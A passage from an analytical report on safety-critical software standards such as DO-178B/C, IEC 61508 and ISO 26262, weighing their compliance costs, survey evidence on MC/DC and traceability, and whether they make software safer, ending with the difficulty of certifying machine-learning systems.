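| IEC 61511 (process plants) | SIL 1–4 | Simpler rules for plant programs in restricted languages; IEC 61508 for most other software | A team with at least one senior person from outside the design team |
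| IEC 62061 (machinery) | SIL 1–3 | Simpler rules for application programs; IEC 61508 for complex components | Usually the manufacturer; an outside body for some machines |
| ISO 13849-1 (machinery) | Performance levels a–e | A simplified process, with extra measures from level c | As for IEC 62061 |
| EN 50716 (railway software) | Basic integrity, then SIL 1–4 | Techniques graded by SIL | An assessor from a separate part of the organisation or outside it |
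| IEC 62304 (medical software) | Classes A–C | More documentation and checking at higher classes; no set coverage measure | Not specified; medical regulators or approved bodies check many devices |

### Did adaptation spread the requirements or dilute them?

Adapting IEC 61508 brought its methods to companies that had found the original unworkable. Japan's national automobile research institute, JARI, formed an advisory committee months before ISO 26262 came out, and more than 20 companies joined a research programme to help interpret the standard. ISO 26262 became so common among component makers that Collins Aerospace had trouble finding parts developed under DO-178.

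The critics' best evidence is that a carmaker can assign a fatal hazard to QM by rating it rare or easy to control, and can have its own staff confirm the rating. Once a function is rated ASIL D, however, the required work is demanding compared with any IEC 61508 level below SIL 4. *Systems and Software Engineering Standards for the Automotive Domain* lists a possible government role in standardising ASILs among the recommendations of an earlier review by the Volpe Center, an American government research body. Such a role would address the weakest point, the rating process, without rewriting the technical requirements.

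Whether a public authority approves the product only partly explains which industries kept strict rules. Railways fit this explanation, since they kept SIL 4 and strict separation of roles. Carmakers fit it less closely because European authorities approve cars too. Medical devices do not fit it well, because regulators scrutinise many of them before sale, yet IEC 62304 is less specific about software techniques than ISO 26262, which no government required.

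## What compliance costs and why companies accepted it

By the late 1990s the FAA had received many complaints about the time and money it took to get software approved under DO-178B. It asked a NASA-led team of five outside experts to find ways to cut costs without making aircraft less safe. Over 120 people came to the team's first workshop and raised more than 200 issues (Hayhurst, Holloway and colleagues 1998, *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*). People who attend such a workshop may be unusually unhappy, so the team then surveyed the industry more widely. The survey results, published under the same title (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues 1999), are the best direct evidence of what companies thought of each requirement and its cost.

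### How the NASA team ran the survey

More than 70 American companies registered 416 employees who had worked with DO-178B. These employees could answer a questionnaire of over 200 questions between December 1998 and February 1999. The University of Virginia's survey centre collected the answers and removed names before the research team saw the answers, so that people could criticise the FAA freely. Of the 300 replies, 292 were complete enough to analyse. About three quarters of the respondents worked for suppliers of airborne equipment, and only 9% for aircraft manufacturers.

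The survey team could not draw a random sample because nobody had a list of everyone who worked under DO-178B. Companies could also register as many people as they liked. Respondents chose between words such as "small" and "substantial" instead of giving amounts. They also had to guess what their companies would do if DO-178B dropped a requirement, and many were engineers who may not have controlled a budget. Respondents with extensive project management experience were more often dissatisfied with the approval process than those with only some (36% against 24%), so senior managers might have cut more than the answers suggest.

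### What respondents said about MC/DC

Only respondents with Level A experience, about 60% of the total, answered the questions on MC/DC. Of these, 67.5% called its cost substantial and another 7% called it nearly prohibitive. 61% expected that their companies would do substantially less MC/DC if DO-178B had not required it, and 10% expected them to do none.

Many respondents had seen little return for the money. When asked how often MC/DC had found errors, 12% said never and 59% said rarely. But 21 people, about one in six of those who answered, reported that it had found safety-critical errors. Some of them may have been colleagues describing the same discovery, but their answers still contradict the common view in the industry at the time that MC/DC never found errors that mattered.

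Counting errors also understates what MC/DC does. One respondent said that knowing about the requirement in advance had improved the design, and no count would include errors avoided this way. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, suggests that MC/DC also serves to force developers to write detailed requirements, because tests written from the requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code.

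Some companies may have paid for MC/DC without getting these benefits. About a third of respondents said they did structural coverage independently of their requirements-based tests. If they chose test inputs by reading the code, they could have reached full coverage without detailed requirements.

Nearly half of respondents (47.5%) rated MC/DC somewhat or extremely valuable for Level A systems, and 50% said it had marginal value or none. But only about 24% expected their companies to do as much MC/DC testing, or almost as much, voluntarily. One possible reason is that companies pay for all of the testing, while much of the benefit goes to passengers and airlines.

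### Requirements that companies would have kept

Answers about other requirements were quite different:

| Requirement | Called the cost substantial or worse | Would do the same or almost as much if DO-178B did not require it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | 32% | 73% |
| Traceability | 55% | 66% |
| Independence | 48% | 58.5% |
| Tool qualification | 40% | At most 37% |
| MC/DC | 74.5% | 24% |

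More people found traceability expensive than tool qualification, but far more would have kept traceability, so price alone does not explain these preferences. Traceability helped people in their daily work, where 91% used it to decide which tests to repeat after a change and 81% to work out what else a change would affect. Of the people with experience of tool qualification, 57% had discovered an error in a checking tool this way. Most still expected their companies to cut back on tool qualification, and some argued that widely used commercial tools should be exempt.

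The survey therefore suggests that DO-178B mostly codified existing practice in quality assurance, traceability and independence, but added a burden with MC/DC and tool qualification, which the team described as non-traditional software engineering practices. But the survey came six years after DO-178B, and 73% of respondents had also worked under DO-178A, so companies may have come to regard traceability as normal because earlier editions required it.

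Some of the cost came from how people applied the standard. Two thirds of respondents did not think DO-178B demanded too many records. But 55% had been told to update documents near the end of a project when the changes affected neither safety nor maintenance, and in most of those cases the updates delayed approval.

### Estimates in dollars and percentages

The survey did not measure what companies spent, and the figures people quote for this are weak. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of research on a software verification tool, reports that full certification of a complex Level A system costs upwards of $25 million and takes five or more years. It also gives figures of 3 to 12 lines of code per engineer per day and about $100 a line. These numbers are second-hand, and people already quoted the same productivity range for DO-178B.

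The figures are also hard to reconcile. At $100 a line, an engineer who produces 3 to 12 lines a day would cost $300 to $1,200 a day. If an engineer actually costs around $1,000 a day with overheads, $100 a line is realistic only for the most productive teams, and the slowest would spend over $300. More importantly, these are total costs, and a company would have to pay much of them even without DO-178 because it would still need to design, write and test the program.

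The extra cost is what matters, and the most widely quoted estimates of it come from Vance Hilderman, a consultant whose firm sells DO-178 training and advice. In *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* (Hilderman, 2014), the estimate is that DO-178B raised software certification costs by 20 to 40%. In Hilderman's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, the same percentages apply simply to "costs", which could be a much larger sum. That paper also says that DO-178C adds 25 to 40% to initial software engineering costs. It compares the levels with ordinary financial or consumer software of medium quality:

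- Level D costs 15% more than such software.
- Level C takes 35% more effort than Level D.
- Level B costs somewhat more than Level C, but much less than people expect.
- Level A costs only slightly more than Level B.

Combining the first two figures, Level C software costs about 55% more than ordinary software (1.15 × 1.35 = 1.55). That is above the 25 to 40% given for DO-178C as a whole, and Levels A and B would cost more. Hilderman bases the estimates on dozens of reviews that compared companies' existing processes with what DO-178 requires, but does not publish the data. A consultant also has reasons to present compliance as expensive enough that companies need advice, but not so expensive that they decide against attempting it.

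*A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) reports that expenses at Level C can grow by more than 150%. Taken literally, this means costs can rise to more than 2.5 times the baseline. But the baseline is nearly the same as Hilderman's, and if the original figure was 150% of ordinary costs, it would agree with the 55% increase above. The two may therefore be the same estimate.

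A later study for the FAA, *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016), called DO-178B software "quite expensive" but gave no figure. Heimdahl and colleagues invited 490 people to take a poll and received 64 usable responses. Almost half of the respondents thought software assurance increased cost, and 57% thought it reduced errors. Heimdahl and colleagues doubted that the benefits of MC/DC justified its cost, partly because companies can structure their code to make the measure easier to satisfy. They still advised the FAA to keep it until somebody developed a better method. Leveson was also on the 1999 team, so the two studies are not completely independent.

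Companies have found ways to spend less while meeting the same objectives. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes how Airbus replaced some of its tests of small pieces of code with mathematical proof, starting with programs for the A380, A400M and A350. It cites industry surveys that report typical savings of 30 to 50%, but Airbus has published no figures of its own. Dassault Aviation, another aircraft manufacturer, reported a more modest saving of about one person-month for each release of its flight software.

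The cost of IEC 61508 is even harder to establish, because several companies share it. A manufacturer pays for careful development and a certificate, while the plant owner pays for the hazard analysis, any extra sensors, and tests over perhaps 30 years. One of the few measurements covers only the work of analyzing what a proposed change could affect. In *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016) interviewed 14 people in Sweden and India who worked on a safety-critical automation system. The interviewees estimated from memory that engineers spent an average of 50 to 100 hours a year on this analysis, or roughly 3 to 6% of a working year. Careful engineers would do some of it even without a standard.

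A good measurement of what either standard costs would compare similar products developed with and without it, using the companies' own accounts. That is difficult in aviation because every company selling airliner software has to satisfy the authorities, so there is almost nobody to compare them with. Without such a study, the safest conclusion is that the extra cost is significant and rises with the software's level, but nobody knows how large it is.

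### Approval as a reason to comply

Companies accepted these costs both by doing the work and through their employees on the committees, who agreed to require it. Legal compulsion is a good explanation of why they did the work under DO-178, since they could not sell an airliner without approval. This explanation fits MC/DC best, because most respondents expected their companies to cut back on it as soon as they were allowed to.

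Rushby attributes the success of aircraft certification partly to a small group of experienced companies that embrace the purpose of the standard and do not merely follow its wording. The survey suggests, however, that some companies did not follow even the wording, although compliance was compulsory. Thirteen respondents with Level A experience said they had not performed MC/DC on either source code or machine code, although Level A requires it. Only 9% of respondents handled derived requirements exactly as DO-178B specified.

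*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) points out that IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU product directive, so compulsion is a weaker explanation for why companies accepted it. DO-178B also had support where aviation regulations did not require it. Of 66 respondents who had worked on ground equipment, such as navigation stations, 85% thought DO-178B suited that equipment as it stood or with minor changes. But most of them had also worked on airborne systems, and suppliers without that experience might have objected.

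### Predictable approval

After the failed projects under DO-178A, companies had good reason to want the authorities' expectations in writing, but DO-178B only partly met that wish. Of the 52 survey respondents who could compare guidance from more than one FAA office, 39 had received inconsistent guidance within three years, and 61% of those 39 said it had caused major additional costs. Half of the respondents who knew their main office well said it had broken a verbal agreement, most often because its staff had changed.

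The problem persisted as the industry gained experience. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), which compares DO-178C with the Common Criteria, a computer security standard, reports that people in aerospace had considerable confidence in DO-178C but still complained that audits were subjective and hard to predict.

These complaints suggest that companies wanted certainty but that their spending on compliance had not secured it. Respondents to the NASA survey mostly asked for more official guidance. For each stage of development, at least 85% rated the FAA's written policy as barely sufficient or insufficient. Workshop participants also called for a level playing field. One respondent argued that inconsistent approval gave the least safe products a competitive advantage, because their makers spent less on satisfying regulators.

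Predictability can explain why companies preferred a detailed standard to a vague one. A short, easy checklist would have been just as predictable, but the authorities would probably have rejected it, so companies could get predictable approval only by agreeing to a standard demanding enough for the authorities.

### Strict rules for the most dangerous functions

MC/DC was easier to accept because it applied only to Level A software. A company that makes cabin lighting would have had more reason to oppose it if the committee had required it for all software. Both standards require more work where a failure would be more dangerous, and *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) says that this approach is meant to prevent over-design as well as under-design.

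But about 72% of the survey's respondents dealt with software at the strict levels, A or B, at least regularly. The survey did not establish how much code fell into each level, so the share of spending that grading saved is unknown. If Hilderman is right that the largest increase in cost comes between Levels D and C, grading mainly helps the makers of the least critical software.

Hilderman's claim that Level A costs little more than Level B is hard to reconcile with the 1999 survey, in which 74.5% of respondents found MC/DC expensive. Better tools may explain part of the difference. Several respondents said their costs had fallen once they began using tools to measure coverage, and others asked for cheaper tools.

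### Who ends up paying

A company may tolerate an expensive requirement if it adds little to the price of the product. If certifying one system cost $25 million, spreading that over 1,000 airliners would add $25,000 to each, a tiny part of an airliner's price. Spreading it over 200 light aircraft would add $125,000 to each, which could make the system impossible to sell. Light aircraft normally use simpler systems, but their makers still have to recover the cost from fewer sales at lower prices.

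Manufacturers have behaved as this explanation predicts. According to *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process*, makers of avionics for light aircraft, drones and air taxis have been working with the authorities on alternatives to DO-178C. The paper argues that cheaper approved equipment could prevent some light-aircraft accidents, such as flying into terrain in bad weather. A columnist in Avionics News (2022) rated the difficulty of certifying avionics at 3 out of 10 for single-engine piston aircraft and 10, "maybe 11", for airliners. So easier rules for small aircraft already offset some of the problem.

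Airliner suppliers complained too, though, and a cost that is small for an aircraft manufacturer may be large for a supplier that makes only fuel gauges. Such a supplier can raise its price more safely if its competitors face the same costs. The demand for a level playing field fits this reasoning but is only indirect evidence for it. None of these studies examined prices to see how much of the cost buyers paid.

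### Newcomers, lawsuits and toolmakers

Established companies might welcome an expensive standard because it hurts new competitors more. Compliance does seem to get cheaper with practice. In the NASA survey, respondents from companies with many approvals reported lower quality assurance costs than those from companies with few, probably because they could spread the same staff and procedures over more projects. The reported cost of independence also fell with experience. Rushby adds that standards can hinder innovation, since they change slowly and may not suit a new design or method of checking it.

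Established companies have an advantage under these rules, but that does not show they wrote the rules to get it. Even if they valued DO-178B as protection from competitors, they still complained about its cost, and those complaints led to the survey. People who had completed six or more DO-178B projects were also slightly more dissatisfied with the approval process than those who had completed fewer (31% against 26%).

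The evidence that fear of lawsuits led companies to accept these standards is stronger outside aviation. German carmakers adopted ISO 26262 soon after the airbag ruling, and British plant owners may have to prove in court that they did enough. The NASA survey did not cover liability, so it cannot show whether the same concern made aircraft suppliers more willing to accept DO-178B.

Other companies earn money from the requirements, including toolmakers such as LDRA, which claims some credit for the coverage objectives. Consultants, assessors and certification companies also have an interest in keeping the work necessary. This may help explain why expensive requirements last. The FAA had no such interest because, unlike the European authorities, it does not charge applicants for certification.

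Toolmakers' income does little to explain why their customers agreed to pay. Aircraft and equipment manufacturers far outnumbered tool vendors on the DO-178B committee, and the inventors of MC/DC worked for Boeing and Rockwell Collins, which would have to pay for it. Customers also tried to reduce what they spent on tools. In the NASA survey, 83% of respondents who had experience with tool qualification supported a national repository of qualified tools, which could have spared companies from each qualifying the same tool.

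## Whether the requirements make software safer

The benefits of DO-178C and IEC 61508 are even harder to measure than their costs. In aviation, there is strong evidence that safety-critical software has a good record. The evidence that the standards produced this record is circumstantial, and for most individual requirements there is almost no evidence that they contributed to it. Defenders of the standards often don't separate these three claims.

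### The record in the air

By 2022, about 27,000 commercial jets were in service. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor report that nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that was developed to DO-178B or DO-178C and failed to meet its requirements. This claim excludes incidents that the aircraft survived and accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified.

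A 2015 post on a safety engineers' mailing list, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, gives a demonstrated failure rate of around one per 100 million hours for critical computers on aircraft like the Airbus A320. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take 300 million hours without a failure. The rate is ten times the target of one per billion hours, but far lower than any test could have demonstrated before the aircraft entered service.

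Pilots deserve some of the credit for aviation safety. In 2005, a unit that supplies flight data failed on a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, and upset the aircraft in flight. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels (2014) gives this example in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* and worries that crews are becoming less able to cope when automation fails.

### Why the record does not reveal its cause

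In May 2014 two NASA researchers held a workshop on how to find out whether software safety standards work. Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (2015) explains that a good safety record could have a cause other than the standard, such as careful developers who both follow the standard and write safe software. Several participants thought that the best teams would build safe software even without the standards. Rushby suggested that safety culture, experience and conservatism might explain part of aviation's success. Outsourcing could erode all three while companies continued to meet every objective.

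The workshop also found no agreement on what it means for a standard to "work". A standard might limit the doubt about whether a system is safe, prevent particular mistakes, keep out incompetent developers, or give certifiers a way to demand improvements. It could do one of these well and another badly.

Graydon and Holloway discuss several kinds of study, each with serious limitations:

| Study | What it could show | Main obstacles |
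|---|---|---|
| Compare the defects or accidents of software built to different standards | Whether some standards go with fewer dangerous faults | Accidents are rare, companies keep defect records private, and industries differ in other ways |
| Plant errors in a program and count how many a technique finds | Whether the technique itself finds errors | Volunteers have little time, and students are easier to recruit than professionals |
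| Ask assessors how they interpret the same objective | Whether companies face the same requirement | Agreement would not show that the requirement helps |
| Add a rule against a known problem and see whether the problem becomes rarer | Whether the new version works better than the old one | The rule may have side effects, and new designs may fail in new ways |

A 2018 trial at the University of Warwick compared three ways of finding 48 errors planted in the requirements and designs of six car functions. Human reviewers, a commercial checking tool and a tool based on formal methods each found all 48. The formal tool also found an unplanted error and was 60 to 80% faster. Daniels and Tudor cite this in favour of formal methods, but Tudor works for the company that makes the tool. The trial is better evidence about speed than about thoroughness, since all three methods found every planted error.

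### Requirements that nobody can check or justify

Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, came across more than 250 software standards and found no evidence that any of them improved products cost-effectively. They were more concerned that the wording of most standards made it impossible to determine whether they did. A draft of IEC 61508, for instance, required source code to be "readable, understandable, and testable", so assessors could rely only on their own opinion.

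Researchers have contrasted software standards with the British standard for pushchairs. All 28 of its requirements concern the pushchair itself, and an assessor can check every one objectively. Britain's defence software standard, 00-55, had 115 requirements, of which 88 concerned the development process. None specified a test of how safe or reliable the finished software was.

The comparison with pushchairs is a little unfair, because pushchairs are alike enough for the same tests to suit all of them, and no practical test can demonstrate the reliability that the most critical software needs. Fenton and Neil accept that assessors must rely on indirect evidence, but object that the standards do not explain how this evidence supports a conclusion. The draft highly recommended that a separate organisation validate SIL 4 software, which makes sense only if outside validation makes SIL 4 reliability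 more likely. But the draft did not indicate how much more likely, or how an assessor should weigh good validation against an unfamiliar design.

One reply is that a vague requirement can still be useful if it lets a capable assessor refuse approval until the developer improves the product. For this to work, the assessor must be independent as well as skilled, and under IEC 61508 the assessor is often a company that the manufacturer has hired.

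The complaint about vagueness doesn't apply to MC/DC, because tools can measure it. But a requirement can be easy to check and still do little for safety. There is little public data on what MC/DC achieves, apart from the few safety-critical errors that respondents to the NASA survey reported.

Ladkin (2011) adds in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* that a company can use a recommended technique without using it well. For example, if a summer student uses a theorem prover to show that a design meets its requirements, the company has used formal methods, which IEC 61508 highly recommends for the most critical software. But the student may have misunderstood the requirements, or the product may use a different version of the design.

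For this reason, Ladkin thinks no one has reliably shown that development methods affect software quality. That gives less reason to expect the techniques listed for a SIL to meet its numerical target, and some critics call the treatment of software SILs incoherent. Ladkin wants the standard to require more evidence about the program itself, such as a demonstration that the code does what the design specifies and that errors such as division by zero cannot cause a dangerous failure. This evidence would not produce a failure rate either, but it would concern the software that people will use.

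### The dispute over statistical evidence

Developers could avoid relying on techniques if they could measure the software's failure rate directly. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and it offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the committee lacked confidence in the available methods. IEC 61508 does offer statistical guidance, in a non-binding annex that suggests how much failure-free history existing software needs to qualify for each SIL. At 95% confidence, the figure is 3,000 demands for SIL 2 and 300,000 for SIL 4. These figures are ten times the minimum under the 3/n rule because they correspond to the strict end of each SIL's range.

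Daniels and Tudor argue that such figures create false confidence, because a program's chance of failure can change from one run to the next. A program that counts its own runs could work perfectly 65,535 times and then be certain to fail because the counter overflows. A program that cannot handle 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would run for about 35,000 hours without trouble and then fail on leap day in 2020.

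Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples break the conditions of the statistical method, which requires each trial to start from a known state and not depend on earlier trials. A nuclear shutdown device that clears its memory after each use can meet these conditions. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call it a textbook mistake to test date-dependent software without sampling the dates on which it will run. They also cite a success at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, where statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that the main computer-based protection system met its requirement to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands.

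The defenders of statistics have the better argument about simple protection systems. But in 2011 Ladkin called the conditions strict enough to make the annex "all but inapplicable in most cases" for software. Both sides agree that testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as one per billion hours.

They disagree more sharply about aviation's record. Daniels and Tudor treat nearly 30 years of service as evidence that meeting DO-178's objectives is sufficient. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is itself a loose statistical argument. To make it rigorous, someone would have to show that most systems had achieved the one-in-a-billion target, and that compliance was the reason, before they could estimate how likely the next aircraft type is to achieve it.

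### Compliance as evidence that software has no faults

The proposal by Rushby and colleagues, introduced earlier, would make that argument more careful. They propose that every level supports the same claim, that the software has no dangerous faults, and that more work makes this claim more probable. This differs from the intuitive view that Level A's extra objectives lead to fewer faults and so to a lower failure rate.

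Flight experience addresses the possibility that the software has a fault. If the probability of no faults is above 90%, they calculate that a regulator can extend confidence to a total of about ten times the number of flights already completed without a failure. A thousand test flights would therefore support confidence up to 10,000 flights, and those, if also completed without a failure, would support confidence up to 100,000. Five such steps lead from 1,000 flights to 100 million. The A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2014.

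To estimate the probability that a program has no faults, they suggested asking certifiers how many of 100 programs that had met a particular group of objectives would ever fail because of a fault those objectives should have caught. They also suggested counting the programs in service that had never failed this way. But certifiers may be overconfident, and a program that has not failed may still contain a fault. The required probability is also high. If an aircraft had ten critical programs, each with an independent 99% chance of being free of dangerous faults, the chance that all ten were would be only about 90%.

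The idea is more immediately useful for a system with a complex main program and a very simple backup. Engineers cannot multiply the two programs' failure probabilities, because both may fail on the same difficult inputs. But Ladkin describes a proof by Littlewood and Rushby that engineers can multiply the main program's failure probability by the probability that the backup contains any fault. If each probability is one in 1,000, the product is one in a million. Adding one in 100,000 for mistakes that affect both programs, such as a misunderstood requirement, gives about 1.1 in 100,000, almost all of it from those shared mistakes.

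### The argument that DO-178C leaves out

Rushby and colleagues explain how compliance could justify confidence, but not why DO-178C's particular objectives should provide it. DO-178C aims to give enough confidence in safety to meet the airworthiness rules, but its text does not directly explain how the objectives do this, so Holloway reconstructed the argument. Critics can use the reconstruction to examine what each objective contributes and what is missing.

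*Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (McDermid, 2014) gives a small example of this kind of analysis, using a different method. It examines the claim that software meets its safety requirements because it has passed requirements-based tests with MC/DC. One doubt is that the program might still divide by zero or have a similar run-time error. Code reviews or automated analysis can address that doubt, but this raises new doubts about whether the reviewers are competent and whether the tool works.

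The reconstruction showed that no objective calls for complete requirements, but it cannot establish that the other steps work in practice, where companies and assessors may interpret the same words differently. It is also not necessarily the committee's own argument, because the members disagreed about the reasons for the objectives.

### Whether the rules address the main causes of failure

HSE's study of 34 control-system incidents gives some idea of where mistakes arise. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists the share of incidents with their primary cause in each phase, which the table compares with what the standards cover:

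| Phase | Share of incidents | DO-178C | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | Covers software requirements, but takes system requirements from others | Covers hazards and safety requirements |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | Covers changes to the software | Covers changes to the whole safety system |
| Design and implementation | 15% | Covers software in great detail | Covers hardware and software |
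| Operation and maintenance | 15% | Does not cover | Covers |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | Does not cover | Covers |

IEC 61508 matches these causes better than DO-178C, partly because HSE's findings influenced it. Aviation has other rules for the phases that DO-178C leaves out. But a standard can cover a phase without preventing mistakes in it. The sample is small, as Brazendale warned, and even if it were random, the true share of incidents due to specification could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%.

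HSE's *Out of control* (2003) also cannot show whether IEC 61508 helped, because it kept the analysis from its 1995 edition, which came out before the standard. *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, by Bowell, Cleland and Emmet, described HSE's plans to collect anonymised data on many incidents and classify their causes to match IEC 61508. Such data could help show which mistakes still occur under the standard.

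### The Boeing 737 MAX and other unsafe requirements

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019. Both had MCAS, software that could automatically push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. According to Daniels and Tudor, MCAS implemented its requirements correctly, but those requirements made it apply full nose-down trim after the sensor failed.

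On this account, stricter testing against the same requirements would have confirmed that the software correctly implemented the dangerous behaviour. MC/DC could have shown that the tests exercised every condition in the code, but not that one faulty sensor had too much influence. The engineers who assess the aircraft's hazards and write the system requirements are supposed to catch that problem.

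Earlier accidents followed the same pattern. An Airbus A320 ran off the runway at Warsaw in 1993, partly because its software kept two of its systems for slowing down from operating until both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. The requirement was presumably meant to prevent those systems from operating in the air, but it also delayed them on the ground.

Defenders of DO-178C can fairly reply that it was never meant to judge system requirements. If the standard prevents most coding mistakes, the remaining accidents should come mainly from bad requirements, as Daniels and Tudor found. Daniels and Tudor recommend writing requirements in formal languages, which tools can check for gaps and contradictions. But these checks cover only dangers that someone has thought to describe, so they might miss a sensor failure that the specification does not mention.

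### Whether stricter levels produce better software

If more demanding rules make software safer, software at the stricter levels should have fewer dangerous faults. McDermid considered it infeasible to link standards to accident rates, and proposed testing whether higher levels at least remove more doubt than lower ones. McDermid suspected that EN 50128, the railway software standard of the time, would fail this test because of how it stated its requirements.

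Daniels cites one relevant comparison, Andy German's 2003 study of software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Automated analysis found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code. The programming language seemed to matter more. Programs in C had consistently high anomaly rates, while the best results came from SPARK, a restricted language designed for rigorous checking. DO-178C leaves the choice of language to the developer.

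This is weak evidence against Level A. Many anomalies are harmless, and the two levels share most of their objectives, so a large difference would have been surprising. Daniels proposed a better test. One team would check an existing open-source program to Level D, while another would check it to Level C and then do the extra work for Levels B and A. Counting the defects found and the hours spent would show what each level's checking adds, but not how many mistakes careful development prevents.

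The best argument for demanding rules is that thorough checking makes software more likely to meet its requirements, and aviation's record is consistent with this. The argument does not show that the requirements themselves are safe, or that the most expensive objectives achieve the most. Daniels warns that, as long as nobody knows why DO-178B works so well, cutting costs by removing an objective that looks unnecessary could lead to an accident.

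## How the same committees have dealt with machine learning

Makers of aircraft, cars and industrial equipment increasingly want to use machine learning, in which developers train a program on examples instead of writing out its rules. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) lists seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path as possible uses in aviation. The trained program is usually a neural network, which turns an input such as a camera image into an answer by multiplying and adding many numbers, called weights. DO-178C and IEC 61508 assume that people write software from requirements. Machine learning therefore tests whether experienced committees backed by safety law can extend their rules to software that works differently.

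### Why coverage and traceability stop working

Suppose a car uses a neural network to brake automatically for pedestrians. A toy version of the network takes two numbers between 0 and 1: x, which measures how closely an object's outline resembles a person's, and y, which measures how fast the car is approaching it. The program calculates 0.8x + 0.9y and brakes if the result is above 1. The weights 0.8 and 0.9 came from training, not from an engineer. The training process adjusted them until the answers fitted the examples.

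Now suppose the developers train it again on different photographs, and the weights come out as 0.2 and 0.9:

| Test | Result with weights 0.8 and 0.9 | Result with weights 0.2 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 1 | 1.7, brakes | 1.1, brakes |
| x = 0, y = 0 | 0, does not brake | 0, does not brake |
| x = 0.9, y = 0.5 | 1.17, brakes | 0.63, does not brake |

The first two tests run every statement and produce both outcomes of the decision. Because the decision has only one condition, they also satisfy MC/DC. Both versions pass these tests with full structural coverage, yet the second drives into a pedestrian the first would brake for. A real network may have millions of weights, but the code that multiplies and adds them can be just as simple.

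Coverage would not catch a wrong number in a trained network or in ordinary code. But in ordinary code a low-level requirement would state the number, so a reviewer could compare the two and ask where the number came from. A trained network has no such requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two bodies' joint committee on machine learning, lists this among the main gaps in current certification. The machine produces the low-level design, and engineers cannot trace it directly to what the aircraft needs.

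High-level requirements are also hard to write. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems, gives the example of a requirement to detect all pedestrians (reprinted in Bureau of Indian Standards, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024). Engineers would struggle to list everyone this covers, such as a person in a wheelchair, so the training photographs partly act as the specification. If none of them shows a wheelchair, the network may not learn to detect wheelchair users as pedestrians, and tests on photographs from the same collection will not reveal the omission.

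Such problems contributed to a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an experimental Uber car hit a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, recounts that the car sensed her and the bicycle but kept changing its classification of them during the last five seconds before the crash. Another cause was that Uber had disabled the manufacturer's braking system.

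TR 5469 goes through IEC 61508's tables of software techniques and finds that most of the techniques still apply to machine learning, including configuration management, fault analysis and repeating tests after a change. Coding standards suit the software libraries that run a neural network, but hardly the trained model. Formal proof is possible for parts of the system but rarely for the whole.

Statistical testing is also still an option, but the test encounters must be representative of future driving, which is hard to show because nobody can list every kind of pedestrian.

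### What IEC 61508 advises against

The entry on AI in IEC 61508 covers only its use for fault correction. It is item 5 in the software part's table on architecture, listed as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". *AI at work* (2021) reports that the 2010 edition makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

The guidance to the first edition, IEC (2000), describes using AI to help forecast and correct faults, and to support maintenance and supervision, while a system is running, with rules that might come directly from the specifications. It calls this use of AI "very efficient" but then refers readers to the negative recommendation. The suggested reading dates from 1986 and 1989, and one of the two works is about expert systems, which apply rules obtained from human specialists.

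A network that detects pedestrians does not correct faults, so the entry does not cover it. Yet *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, says that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* goes further and says that IEC 61508 practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. That overstates the restriction even for fault correction, because developers may use a technique marked "not recommended" if they justify it.

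The narrower reading still does not make learned software acceptable, because developers must also meet the requirements on specification, design and verification. Ladkin points out that IEC 61508's techniques cannot handle "black box" software, whose internal workings nobody can analyse. The rest of the standard is therefore a bigger obstacle than the entry on AI. That entry was under review for future editions, according to TR 5469.

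### A report for industry, and requirements still in draft

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), came from the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, not from the IEC committee that maintains IEC 61508. Work was under way by 2021. Its catalogue entry gives a publication date in January 2024, seven months after the due date.

The report puts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing, and for Class III nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out. Deep neural networks will probably fall into Class II or III. The report also grades how a system uses AI, which for the pressure vessel in the earlier example might look like this:

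| Usage level | Example |
|---|---|
| A1 | AI decides when to close the inlet valve |
| A2 | AI inside the safety system looks for signs of a failing sensor, but makes no decisions |
| B1 and B2 | Engineers use AI while developing the shutdown program |
| C | AI runs the ordinary controls, which affects how often the pressure rises |
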